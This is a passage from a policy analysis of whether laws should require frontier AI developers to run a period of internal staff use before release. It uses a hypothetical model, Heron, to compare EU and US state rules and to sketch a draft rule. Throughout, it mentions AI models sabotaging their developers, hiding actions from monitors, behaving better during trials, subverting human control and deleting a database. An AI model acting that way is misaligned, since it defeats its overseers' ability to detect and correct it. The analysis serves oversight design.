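Pistillo considers three other arguments that the Act applies before release. Making a system available for the developer's own business in the EU might count as placing it on the market. The Act covers "deployers" located in the EU, which could include Larch's Dublin staff. It also covers systems whose output is used in the EU, so it might apply if Heron ran in California and wrote reports for Dublin. All four arguments need some connection with the EU, so a company that kept its staff, its systems and their output elsewhere could probably avoid the Act until release.

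There are three main objections:

1. The Act distinguishes AI systems from the general-purpose models inside them, and for models it refers only to placing them on the market. A company that keeps a model to itself seems to have placed nothing on the market. Pistillo's answer relies on Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts the system into service. Staff normally use a model through a system, such as a coding agent with access to the company's files.
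2. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo reads this as the time before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, Heron's weeks in the sandbox would be exempt, but not its use by staff from April.
3. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. This is the most difficult objection, because the Act doesn't define scientific research, and a developer might say that improving AI is exactly that. Pistillo distinguishes it from "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers. In the EU's chemicals law, for comparison, scientific research means laboratory-scale work under controlled conditions that isn't aimed at developing a product.

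Pistillo's reading seems persuasive for Heron, which reads contracts, repairs the billing system and helps build Larch's next product. A model that its developer trained only for AI research and never meant to sell would be a harder case. Pistillo acknowledges that the European Commission could interpret scientific research more broadly, perhaps to include projects on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider.

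The Code of Practice for general-purpose models covers internal use in more detail. It explains how developers can comply with the Act, but it binds only companies that sign it. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, the Code's definition of "use" includes the signatory's own use. Signatories must treat a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and guard against insiders or models that try to steal weights or sabotage the company. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Kwon and Casper note that this covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if the model is never released, so the theft of Heron's weights might be reportable in the EU but not in California.

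Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must also give the EU's AI Office a detailed report. The report must describe how the model has been used, including any use to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This is the closest any duty now in force comes to making internal use part of the evidence for release. But a developer whose staff had never used the model could say so in the report and still release the model.

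| Law | Before internal use | During internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Framework covering internal risk and the review of safeguards before "extensive" internal use | Risk summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule; critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Public transparency report |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same framework; disclosure statement before developing a model | Risk summary every three months or on a schedule the state accepts; critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Public transparency report |
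| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice (coverage of purely internal models disputed) | For signatories, a framework for assessing risk throughout a model's life | For signatories, new assessments after material changes; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | For signatories, a detailed report to the AI Office that describes past use |

### Gaps in the existing laws

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in how these laws treat internal deployment: their scope is unclear, assessments happen at fixed points, and regulators lack information.

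Neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use. It could depend on how many weeks the model has been in use, how many people use it, or how much of the company's work relies on it. Larch could reasonably claim that forty researchers in a sandbox were not using Heron extensively, but it might say the same about 300 engineers on a pilot. A rule requiring a minimum number of weeks of internal use would face the same problem, except that developers would gain by saying extensive use had begun long ago, whereas under SB 53 they gain by saying it has not begun.

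The revenue threshold leaves another gap. A company with no product may have little or no revenue, so even if it trained an extremely capable model, California would not require it to provide a framework or summaries of internal risk. It would still have to report critical safety incidents. Outsiders are also least likely to see the models of a developer that sells nothing.

Timing is a problem because internal systems change between assessments. Suppose Larch assesses Heron on 1 April, then trains it further on the company's own code and connects it to a few more tools each week. By June, Heron may be far better at navigating Larch's network. If Larch considered each change too small to matter, it would not have had to reassess Heron. The EU's Code improves on fixed dates by requiring an update when capabilities change materially, for instance through access to more tools, but the developer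 still decides which changes are material.

Some models also have no clear first day of internal use, because access spreads gradually through the company. Kwon and Casper argue that a check before deployment works badly for these models, and a minimum period of internal use would have the same problem.

Regulators' lack of information about internal models may be the hardest gap to close. When a model goes on sale, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Regulators get no such signals about an internal model. They may have the power to demand documents, but they need to know a system exists before they can ask about it. A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have required developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request. But as Kwon and Casper point out, a company that kept its model internal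 could have broken the law for years without the regulator finding out, unless an employee reported it.

When developers do report, they give the regulator summaries rather than the underlying data, and neither state has a procedure for checking those summaries. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit trial plans to the government before testing begins. An internal-use requirement would help a little, since a regulator would have to learn that a model existed and when staff got access to it. Verifying what staff then saw would take better reporting or outside assessors.

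### Federal holds on release

No US statute requires developers to use frontier systems internally before release, but the government has delayed or restricted several releases in 2026. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) calls its approach "voluntary preclearance". According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order called for a framework in which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

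The government soon used stronger powers. On 12 June, Commerce Department export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company restored access on 1 July. Lawfare also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Judging by its article's title, Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice.

A hold of this kind can create an internal-only period. Suppose Larch is ready to release Heron on 1 June but first gives the government 30 days to examine it. Larch's 3,000 employees keep using Heron during the review, while the public waits until 1 July. Anthropic recently reached a pace of 28 points a year on the capabilities index. At that pace, the 30 days add about 2.3 points to the gap between what staff and customers can use. If Larch had handed Heron over on 1 May, while staff were already using it, the review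 would have finished before the planned release and added nothing to the gap.

No publicly known federal rules govern what a developer must do with a model during such a hold. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the government would not disclose details of its framework. Larch could spend June monitoring every action Heron takes and fixing the problems it finds, but it could also let staff use Heron unmonitored or have Heron work on its own successor. California would require a summary of any assessment of internal risk, but perhaps not until after the hold had ended. A compulsory internal period therefore burdens the public without any assurance that Larch will learn from it.

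Neither of the summer's two interventions was a period of purely internal use. Fable 5 was already public, so its withdrawal left customers without it for 19 days. The controls barred foreign nationals, so they may also have restricted some of Anthropic's employees. The GPT-5.6 intervention was closer to a limited external release.

The administration has since added voluntary commitments. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment in September to independent audits and "robust internal controls", though it is not legally binding. On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on deadlines, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by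 the end of the month, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for the controls and board reviews are due in January. Auditors could eventually show outsiders more of what happens during internal use, depending on what the companies let them see and publish.

### Bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious frontier AI bills as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of the bills, as the paper describes them, includes a minimum period of internal use.

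The SAFE AI Act, now a discussion draft, goes furthest on internal models. Its sponsors are Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. They would therefore carry out a pre-internal assessment of Heron in March, before Larch opened it to staff. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

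Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to verify models, and a company could probably satisfy either bill even if its staff had made very little ordinary use of the model.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so the duties in California and New York would remain. An earlier draft, released in June by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, again in exchange for overriding state AI laws,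 according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Khan warns that if Congress displaces state laws before federal evaluation methods exist, there could be a period when neither system works.

Another House bill, unveiled after the Hugging Face break-in, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

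Congress has passed none of these proposals, and any that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. If the SAFE AI Act passed, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after enactment. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, government evaluators would probably not be testing models before internal use until the summer of 2028.

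## How could a requirement be written to work?

The easiest internal-use requirement to write is a minimum number of weeks, but a developer could comply with it while learning almost nothing about its model. Suppose the law sets eight weeks, and a developer in a hurry asks twenty people in its legal department to have the model summarise one contract a week each. That produces 160 tasks, all of one kind. Even if nothing went wrong, the model could still be failing on up to about one contract in fifty, by the rule of three. The developer could then legally release the model without having tested it on writing code, giving medical advice or operating a computer, even though the public could use it for all three.

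### Starting the clock

If the period starts when training ends, Larch can leave Heron idle on a server for eight weeks. If it starts when the first employee gets access, Larch has a reason to hand Heron over before checking it properly. A definition that Charnock and colleagues wrote for disclosure rules helps here. They count a model as internally deployed once it does "privileged tasks", which materially shape the developer's research or infrastructure. These include AI research, producing training data and evaluating other models. Under this definition, Larch couldn't avoid the rule by calling a model an experiment while it helped to build the next one. A trial period should also cover ordinary office work, since customers will use Heron for that.

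There also has to be a record of when internal use began and which version staff were using, because engineers can alter an internal system at any time. A rule could require Larch to file a dated notice at the start with a cryptographic fingerprint of Heron's weights, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. An inspector could then check which version staff had used without the regulator holding a copy of the weights.

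### Weeks, use or exit criteria

A minimum number of weeks of internal use gives slow-developing faults time to appear, and a minimum amount of use stops the developer from leaving the system idle. Neither makes the developer act on what it finds. Google launched Bard despite plenty of warnings, so a useful rule also needs exit criteria that the system must meet before release.

Larch should have to write those criteria before the period begins, because by May it will know which ones Heron would pass. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that in established risk management, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable at the planning stage, before it analyses the risk. They also find that frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus, which makes good criteria hard to write.

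If the criterion were a month without a serious incident, Larch could meet it by making Heron safer or by looking less hard for incidents, since one that nobody detects wouldn't restart the count. Charnock and colleagues see a similar danger in disclosure rules, which could discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely.

It would be better to test how well Larch detects misbehaviour. An outside assessor could plant fake records of misbehaviour in Larch's logs without warning the monitoring team. If the monitors flag 45 of the 50 planted incidents and also find nine real ones, there were probably about ten real ones in total. That estimate is too low if real misbehaviour is harder to spot than the planted kind, as it would be if Heron hid its actions. Even so, outside testing can find weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR discovered several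 new vulnerabilities during three weeks of attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems.

### Which staff, tasks and versions count

If the rule counted tasks, Larch could raise its total by running many copies of Heron on the same job. The number of different people and kinds of work is harder to inflate, so the rule might require 500 people and five kinds of work, including long tasks in which Heron acts alone.

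Kwon and Casper note that employees can sometimes rewrite a model's standing instructions, change which tools it connects to, or let it call on other AI systems. An engineer who makes these changes is no longer testing what customers will get. Larch should monitor such use closely, because it may be the most dangerous kind, but it shouldn't count towards the period.

Heron will also change during the trial. If every change restarts the eight weeks, Larch will put off repairs, but if no change does, Larch could test an early version and release a different one. A reasonable compromise is to require staff to use the final version for the last two weeks of the trial.

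The same approach works for updates after release. New weights would need two more weeks of staff use. Changes to filters or standing instructions would need one day, which is enough to catch a fault like CrowdStrike's without leaving users exposed to a known problem for weeks. Larch could return to an earlier version at any time.

### Use for AI research

A drafter could either ban Larch from using Heron for AI research until the period ends or allow that use under close review. A short ban would hardly slow Larch's research, and it would hide how Heron behaves in the work where misalignment could do the most damage.

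Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, lists conditions that could define such a review. People must be able to step in before the AI's output enters the wider research process, the output must arrive slowly enough for them to assess it, and they must have enough information to judge whether it is safe. For Heron, this could mean that a person reviews every change it makes to another model's training. These reviews would take up researchers' time, and Larch might switch back to the older model to avoid them.

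### Who may end the period

Larch knows the most about Heron and gains the most from releasing it, so its own judgement isn't enough. Giving the decision to the government also has risks. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the US think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the June order against Fable 5 made release decisions appear to depend on a company's relationship with the White House. Government agencies can also take years to decide, while developers release new models every few months. Private auditors might be faster, but Sexton warns that they could approve models without proper scrutiny if developers pay them.

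ARI proposes to address that last problem by passing developers' fees through a fund that the regulator runs, capping the share of an auditor's revenue that can come from one developer, and rotating auditors.

Splitting the decision seems safer than trusting any one of these parties. A named officer at Larch could certify that Heron has met the criteria, an outside assessor could report separately, and the regulator could have a fixed time to object with written reasons. The deadline would protect Larch from a slow regulator, but an understaffed regulator would approve everything by default. That is a real possibility, since CAISI's budget is $15 million and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million a year.

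### The comparison with drug trials

Medicine has the best-known system of compulsory trials before release. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees roughly these stages:

| Stage | Who takes the drug | What the company learns | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers | Safe doses and common side effects | Staff use |
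| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether the drug seems to work, and more side effects | Limited external release |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Whether it works better than a placebo or an existing treatment | The first steps of a staged rollout |
| Approval | Anyone with a prescription | Rare side effects | Full public release |

The company uses the results of phase 1 to choose the doses for phase 2. It also decides whether to continue, but the FDA sees the plans beforehand and can halt a trial. Only the FDA can approve the drug for sale.

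An internal-use requirement is like a law that allows a drug to be sold after only phase 1 trials. Employees resemble the healthy volunteers in those trials because there are fairly few of them and they differ from the product's eventual users. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument for adding later stages of testing than for lengthening the first.

*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that approval suits frontier AI because developers follow a standard process that maps well onto regulatory checkpoints. This describes training and release better than internal use, where systems change all the time, unlike a drug, which is the same molecule in every trial phase.

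The comparison is weaker in other ways too. A drug trial mainly endangers volunteers, whereas Heron could break into the systems of a company that has never heard of it. A drug also can't recognise that it is in a trial and behave better until the trial ends, or help design the next drug. Drug companies can often compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't, while Larch has no agreed measure of whether Heron is safe.

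### Who would have to comply

Developers that already wait would lose little, but a small company would find it much harder to comply. Twenty employees who each give a model five tasks a day would need 6,000 working days, or about 24 years, to complete the 600,000 tasks that Larch's staff complete in eight weeks. Most small companies could be exempt. ARI's blueprint covers only developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A test based on spending would also cover a rich laboratory with no sales, which California's revenue threshold does not cover. If such a laboratory had few staff, it could bring in outside testers to make up the shortfall.

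Legislators could also vary the duties by developer size. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes three tiers in the FRONTIER Act. Every frontier developer would publish transparency reports, larger ones would add quarterly assessments of the risk from internal deployment, and the largest would need independent auditors.

Developers that publish weights should probably face the strictest version, because they can't withdraw a faulty model. A rule could make them offer a model through an online service some weeks before publishing the weights. But many of these developers are in China, where an American inspector couldn't check who had used a model or for how long. The United States could ban the sale of models that hadn't met the requirement, but it would struggle to stop people downloading them. Some customers might then turn to less tested models while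 Larch waited. A two-week delay probably wouldn't drive many away, but a six-month delay might.

### Costs and enforcement

The rule's main drawback is delay, both for Larch and for people who would benefit from Heron, such as engineers waiting to repair their software. Larch would also have to monitor more sessions and keep better records. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting on internal models to come at the start, when a company lists those models and sets up its procedures, but they didn't estimate the amount.

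Penalties need to be large enough to deter violations. If Heron would bring in $40 million a week, two extra weeks of internal use would cost Larch $80 million in sales. If the maximum fine were $1 million, as it is for each violation of California's frontier AI law, breaking the rule would be much cheaper than obeying it. A ban on selling the model until it had completed the period of internal use would be harder to treat as a business expense than a fine.

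An inspector could compare the fingerprint with Larch's access logs and interview some of the employees said to have used Heron. A company could still falsify its logs, so the rule would also depend on staff willing to report it. ARI would protect such employees by law and punish developers for knowingly false statements or missing records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. Protecting truthful disclosure is especially important for an internal-use requirement, because its purpose is to make companies find their own faults.

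### Measures that could replace it or join it

Assessing a model before staff start using it addresses harm during that use, which a period of staff use can't itself prevent. The assessment is only a partial defence, since Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed the model's reckless behaviour. It may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. A test just before staff use would have missed it too.

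Disclosure addresses outsiders' ignorance of internal models, including those that a company never releases. Charnock and colleagues divide what a developer should disclose into four categories:

1. Capabilities, such as how its internal models differ from its public ones.
2. Usage, such as which tasks they do and how long they work without a person steering them.
3. Safety mitigations, such as how it monitors them and whether it has tried to fool the monitors.
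4. Governance, such as who has access and which uses it forbids.

Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They favor scaling each report's depth to the increase in capability or risk, so that a developer with little new to report could mostly reaffirm its last one.

They concede that outsiders can't easily verify such reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead. That seems optimistic, since Anthropic said publicly that its research was not yet twice as fast without saying how close to two its private estimate was.

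Embedded assessors, who are outsiders working inside the company, could check the reports and address the problem of a developer judging itself. OpenAI announced its first programme of this kind on 16 November 2026, and it shows how much depends on the terms. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. Among other things, the team will investigate whether models try to subvert human control during internal deployment. An internal-use requirement ought to answer that question, which OpenAI has so far answered mostly by itself.

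The assessors have less freedom than employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complaining that none of the four assessor organisations can read OpenAI's Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

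Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a more serious restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model during the six-week pilot, but under its agreement it cannot publish results about such models. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the unredacted findings. Under these terms, a company could learn that a model it used internally was unsafe, and the assessors could not tell the public.

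OpenAI's terms for outside assessors have improved. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) explained that the company reviewed and approved assessors' publications. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, apart from redactions that OpenAI may request, and can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet the promise of employee-level access that Sam Altman made in September. A law could give outside assessors a right to the terms that OpenAI now grants voluntarily.

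Eight weeks of staff use without a disaster don't show that Heron is safe. A safety case would explain what can be concluded from them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Staff use could supply some of the evidence, but the safety case would have to explain why evidence from lawyers and engineers applies to teenagers.

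*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* suggests that a developer deploying a model internally need only argue that it adds no meaningful risk beyond that of public AI systems and other tools. This is more realistic than demanding zero risk. But public models keep getting more capable, so a series of small, acceptable increases in risk could add up to a large one.

Cotra thinks companies' claims are still too vague for outsiders to verify, and she would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Publishing it would help rival companies copy safety methods that work and let other scientists judge the investigators. If she is right, companies required by law to submit full safety cases now would have to base them mostly on guesses.

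Limited external release reduces the harm of waiting. Sexton wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get models first, as Anthropic's security partners did with Mythos Preview. Such defenders can also find faults that Larch's staff would miss, since Larch doesn't run a power grid.

A staged rollout tests a system on members of the public, who differ from employees, and limits the damage while the developer learns. If only 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had received the sycophantic GPT-4o update in the first week, it would have reached about 5 million people. Their complaints might not have been enough to alert OpenAI, though, since its earlier test on a small group had looked good. Someone therefore needs to decide before a rollout what to measure, and the developer needs a working way to restore the old version.

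Federal review draws on knowledge and powers that a company doesn't have. Sexton's proposal would require a review of every frontier model before release, with advice from intelligence agencies that hold classified information about threats. Any decision to block a model would be temporary and reversible where possible. Sexton objects that the FRONTIER Act, as it stood in August, did not require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

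ARI's plan would cover internal deployment as well as release. Government examiners would check each developer's safety practices continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development or use, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. ARI's plan offers far more protection than Sexton's when a company never intends to release a model.

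### An illustrative rule

The draft below is only an illustration, and its numbers are guesses. It combines a period of internal use with several of these other measures:

1. Before staff use a new frontier model for ordinary work or AI research, the developer must assess whether internal use is safe. It must file the results with the regulator in confidence, together with the start date, a fingerprint of the weights and the exit criteria.
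2. The developer may not release the model to the public until at least 500 people have used it over six weeks for five kinds of work, including long tasks in which it acts alone. Selected outsiders may take part. A person must review any change the model makes to another model's training.
3. The developer must monitor all of this use, and its monitors must catch 90% of the incidents that an outside assessor plants. It must find the cause of every serious incident and fix or block it. Serious incidents include damaging systems, entering them without permission, and giving advice that could kill or badly injure someone who followed it.
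4. The version for release must spend the final two weeks in staff use with the customers' safeguards. After release, new weights need two weeks of staff use, and changes to filters or instructions need one day. The developer may restore an earlier version at any time.
5. A named officer must certify that the model has met these conditions, and the assessor must report separately. The regulator then has 14 days to object with written reasons. Release begins with 1% of users for a week, and the developer may publish weights only after four weeks of public access through a service that it can switch off.
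6. For as long as staff use the model, the developer must report on it every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, and must give outside assessors access. The regulator may ask a court to suspend internal use that threatens severe harm.

In the first case, a rival launches a better model on 10 April, and Larch wants to start selling Heron within days. The six weeks end on 13 May and the regulator's 14 days end on 27 May, which is also when a bare eight-week minimum would end. But twenty lawyers and 160 contracts would not be enough internal use for Larch to release Heron on that date.

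Now suppose Heron deletes a shared database on 25 April. Larch finds the cause and has a retrained version ready by 5 May. That version finishes its two weeks with staff on 19 May, and Larch can begin the release on 2 June. The repair delays the release by six days, which is short enough that Larch has no strong reason to hide the incident.

Google would easily have met the numerical requirements with Bard, which 80,000 employees had helped to test. But Bard's advice on landing a plane would have counted as a serious incident. Google couldn't have stopped a 2023 chatbot from ever inventing facts, but it could have made Bard decline questions about flying. A regulator that required developers to eliminate invented facts would have kept every chatbot of the time off the market, including ChatGPT.

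A model that is never released is a harder test. Suppose Larch decides in May that Heron is worth more as a research tool than as a product. A law that only set a minimum period of internal use would have no further effect. Under the draft, Larch would already have assessed Heron and told the regulator that it exists. It would have to report again around the end of June and every 90 days after that, and outside assessors could examine how its researchers use Heron.

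Larch's customers would still fall further behind its staff, because nothing in the draft forces a release. A dishonest company could also file nothing and hope no employee spoke up. All of the draft's protection in this case comes from the assessment, the reports and the outside assessors, which would work just as well in a law with no minimum period of internal use.
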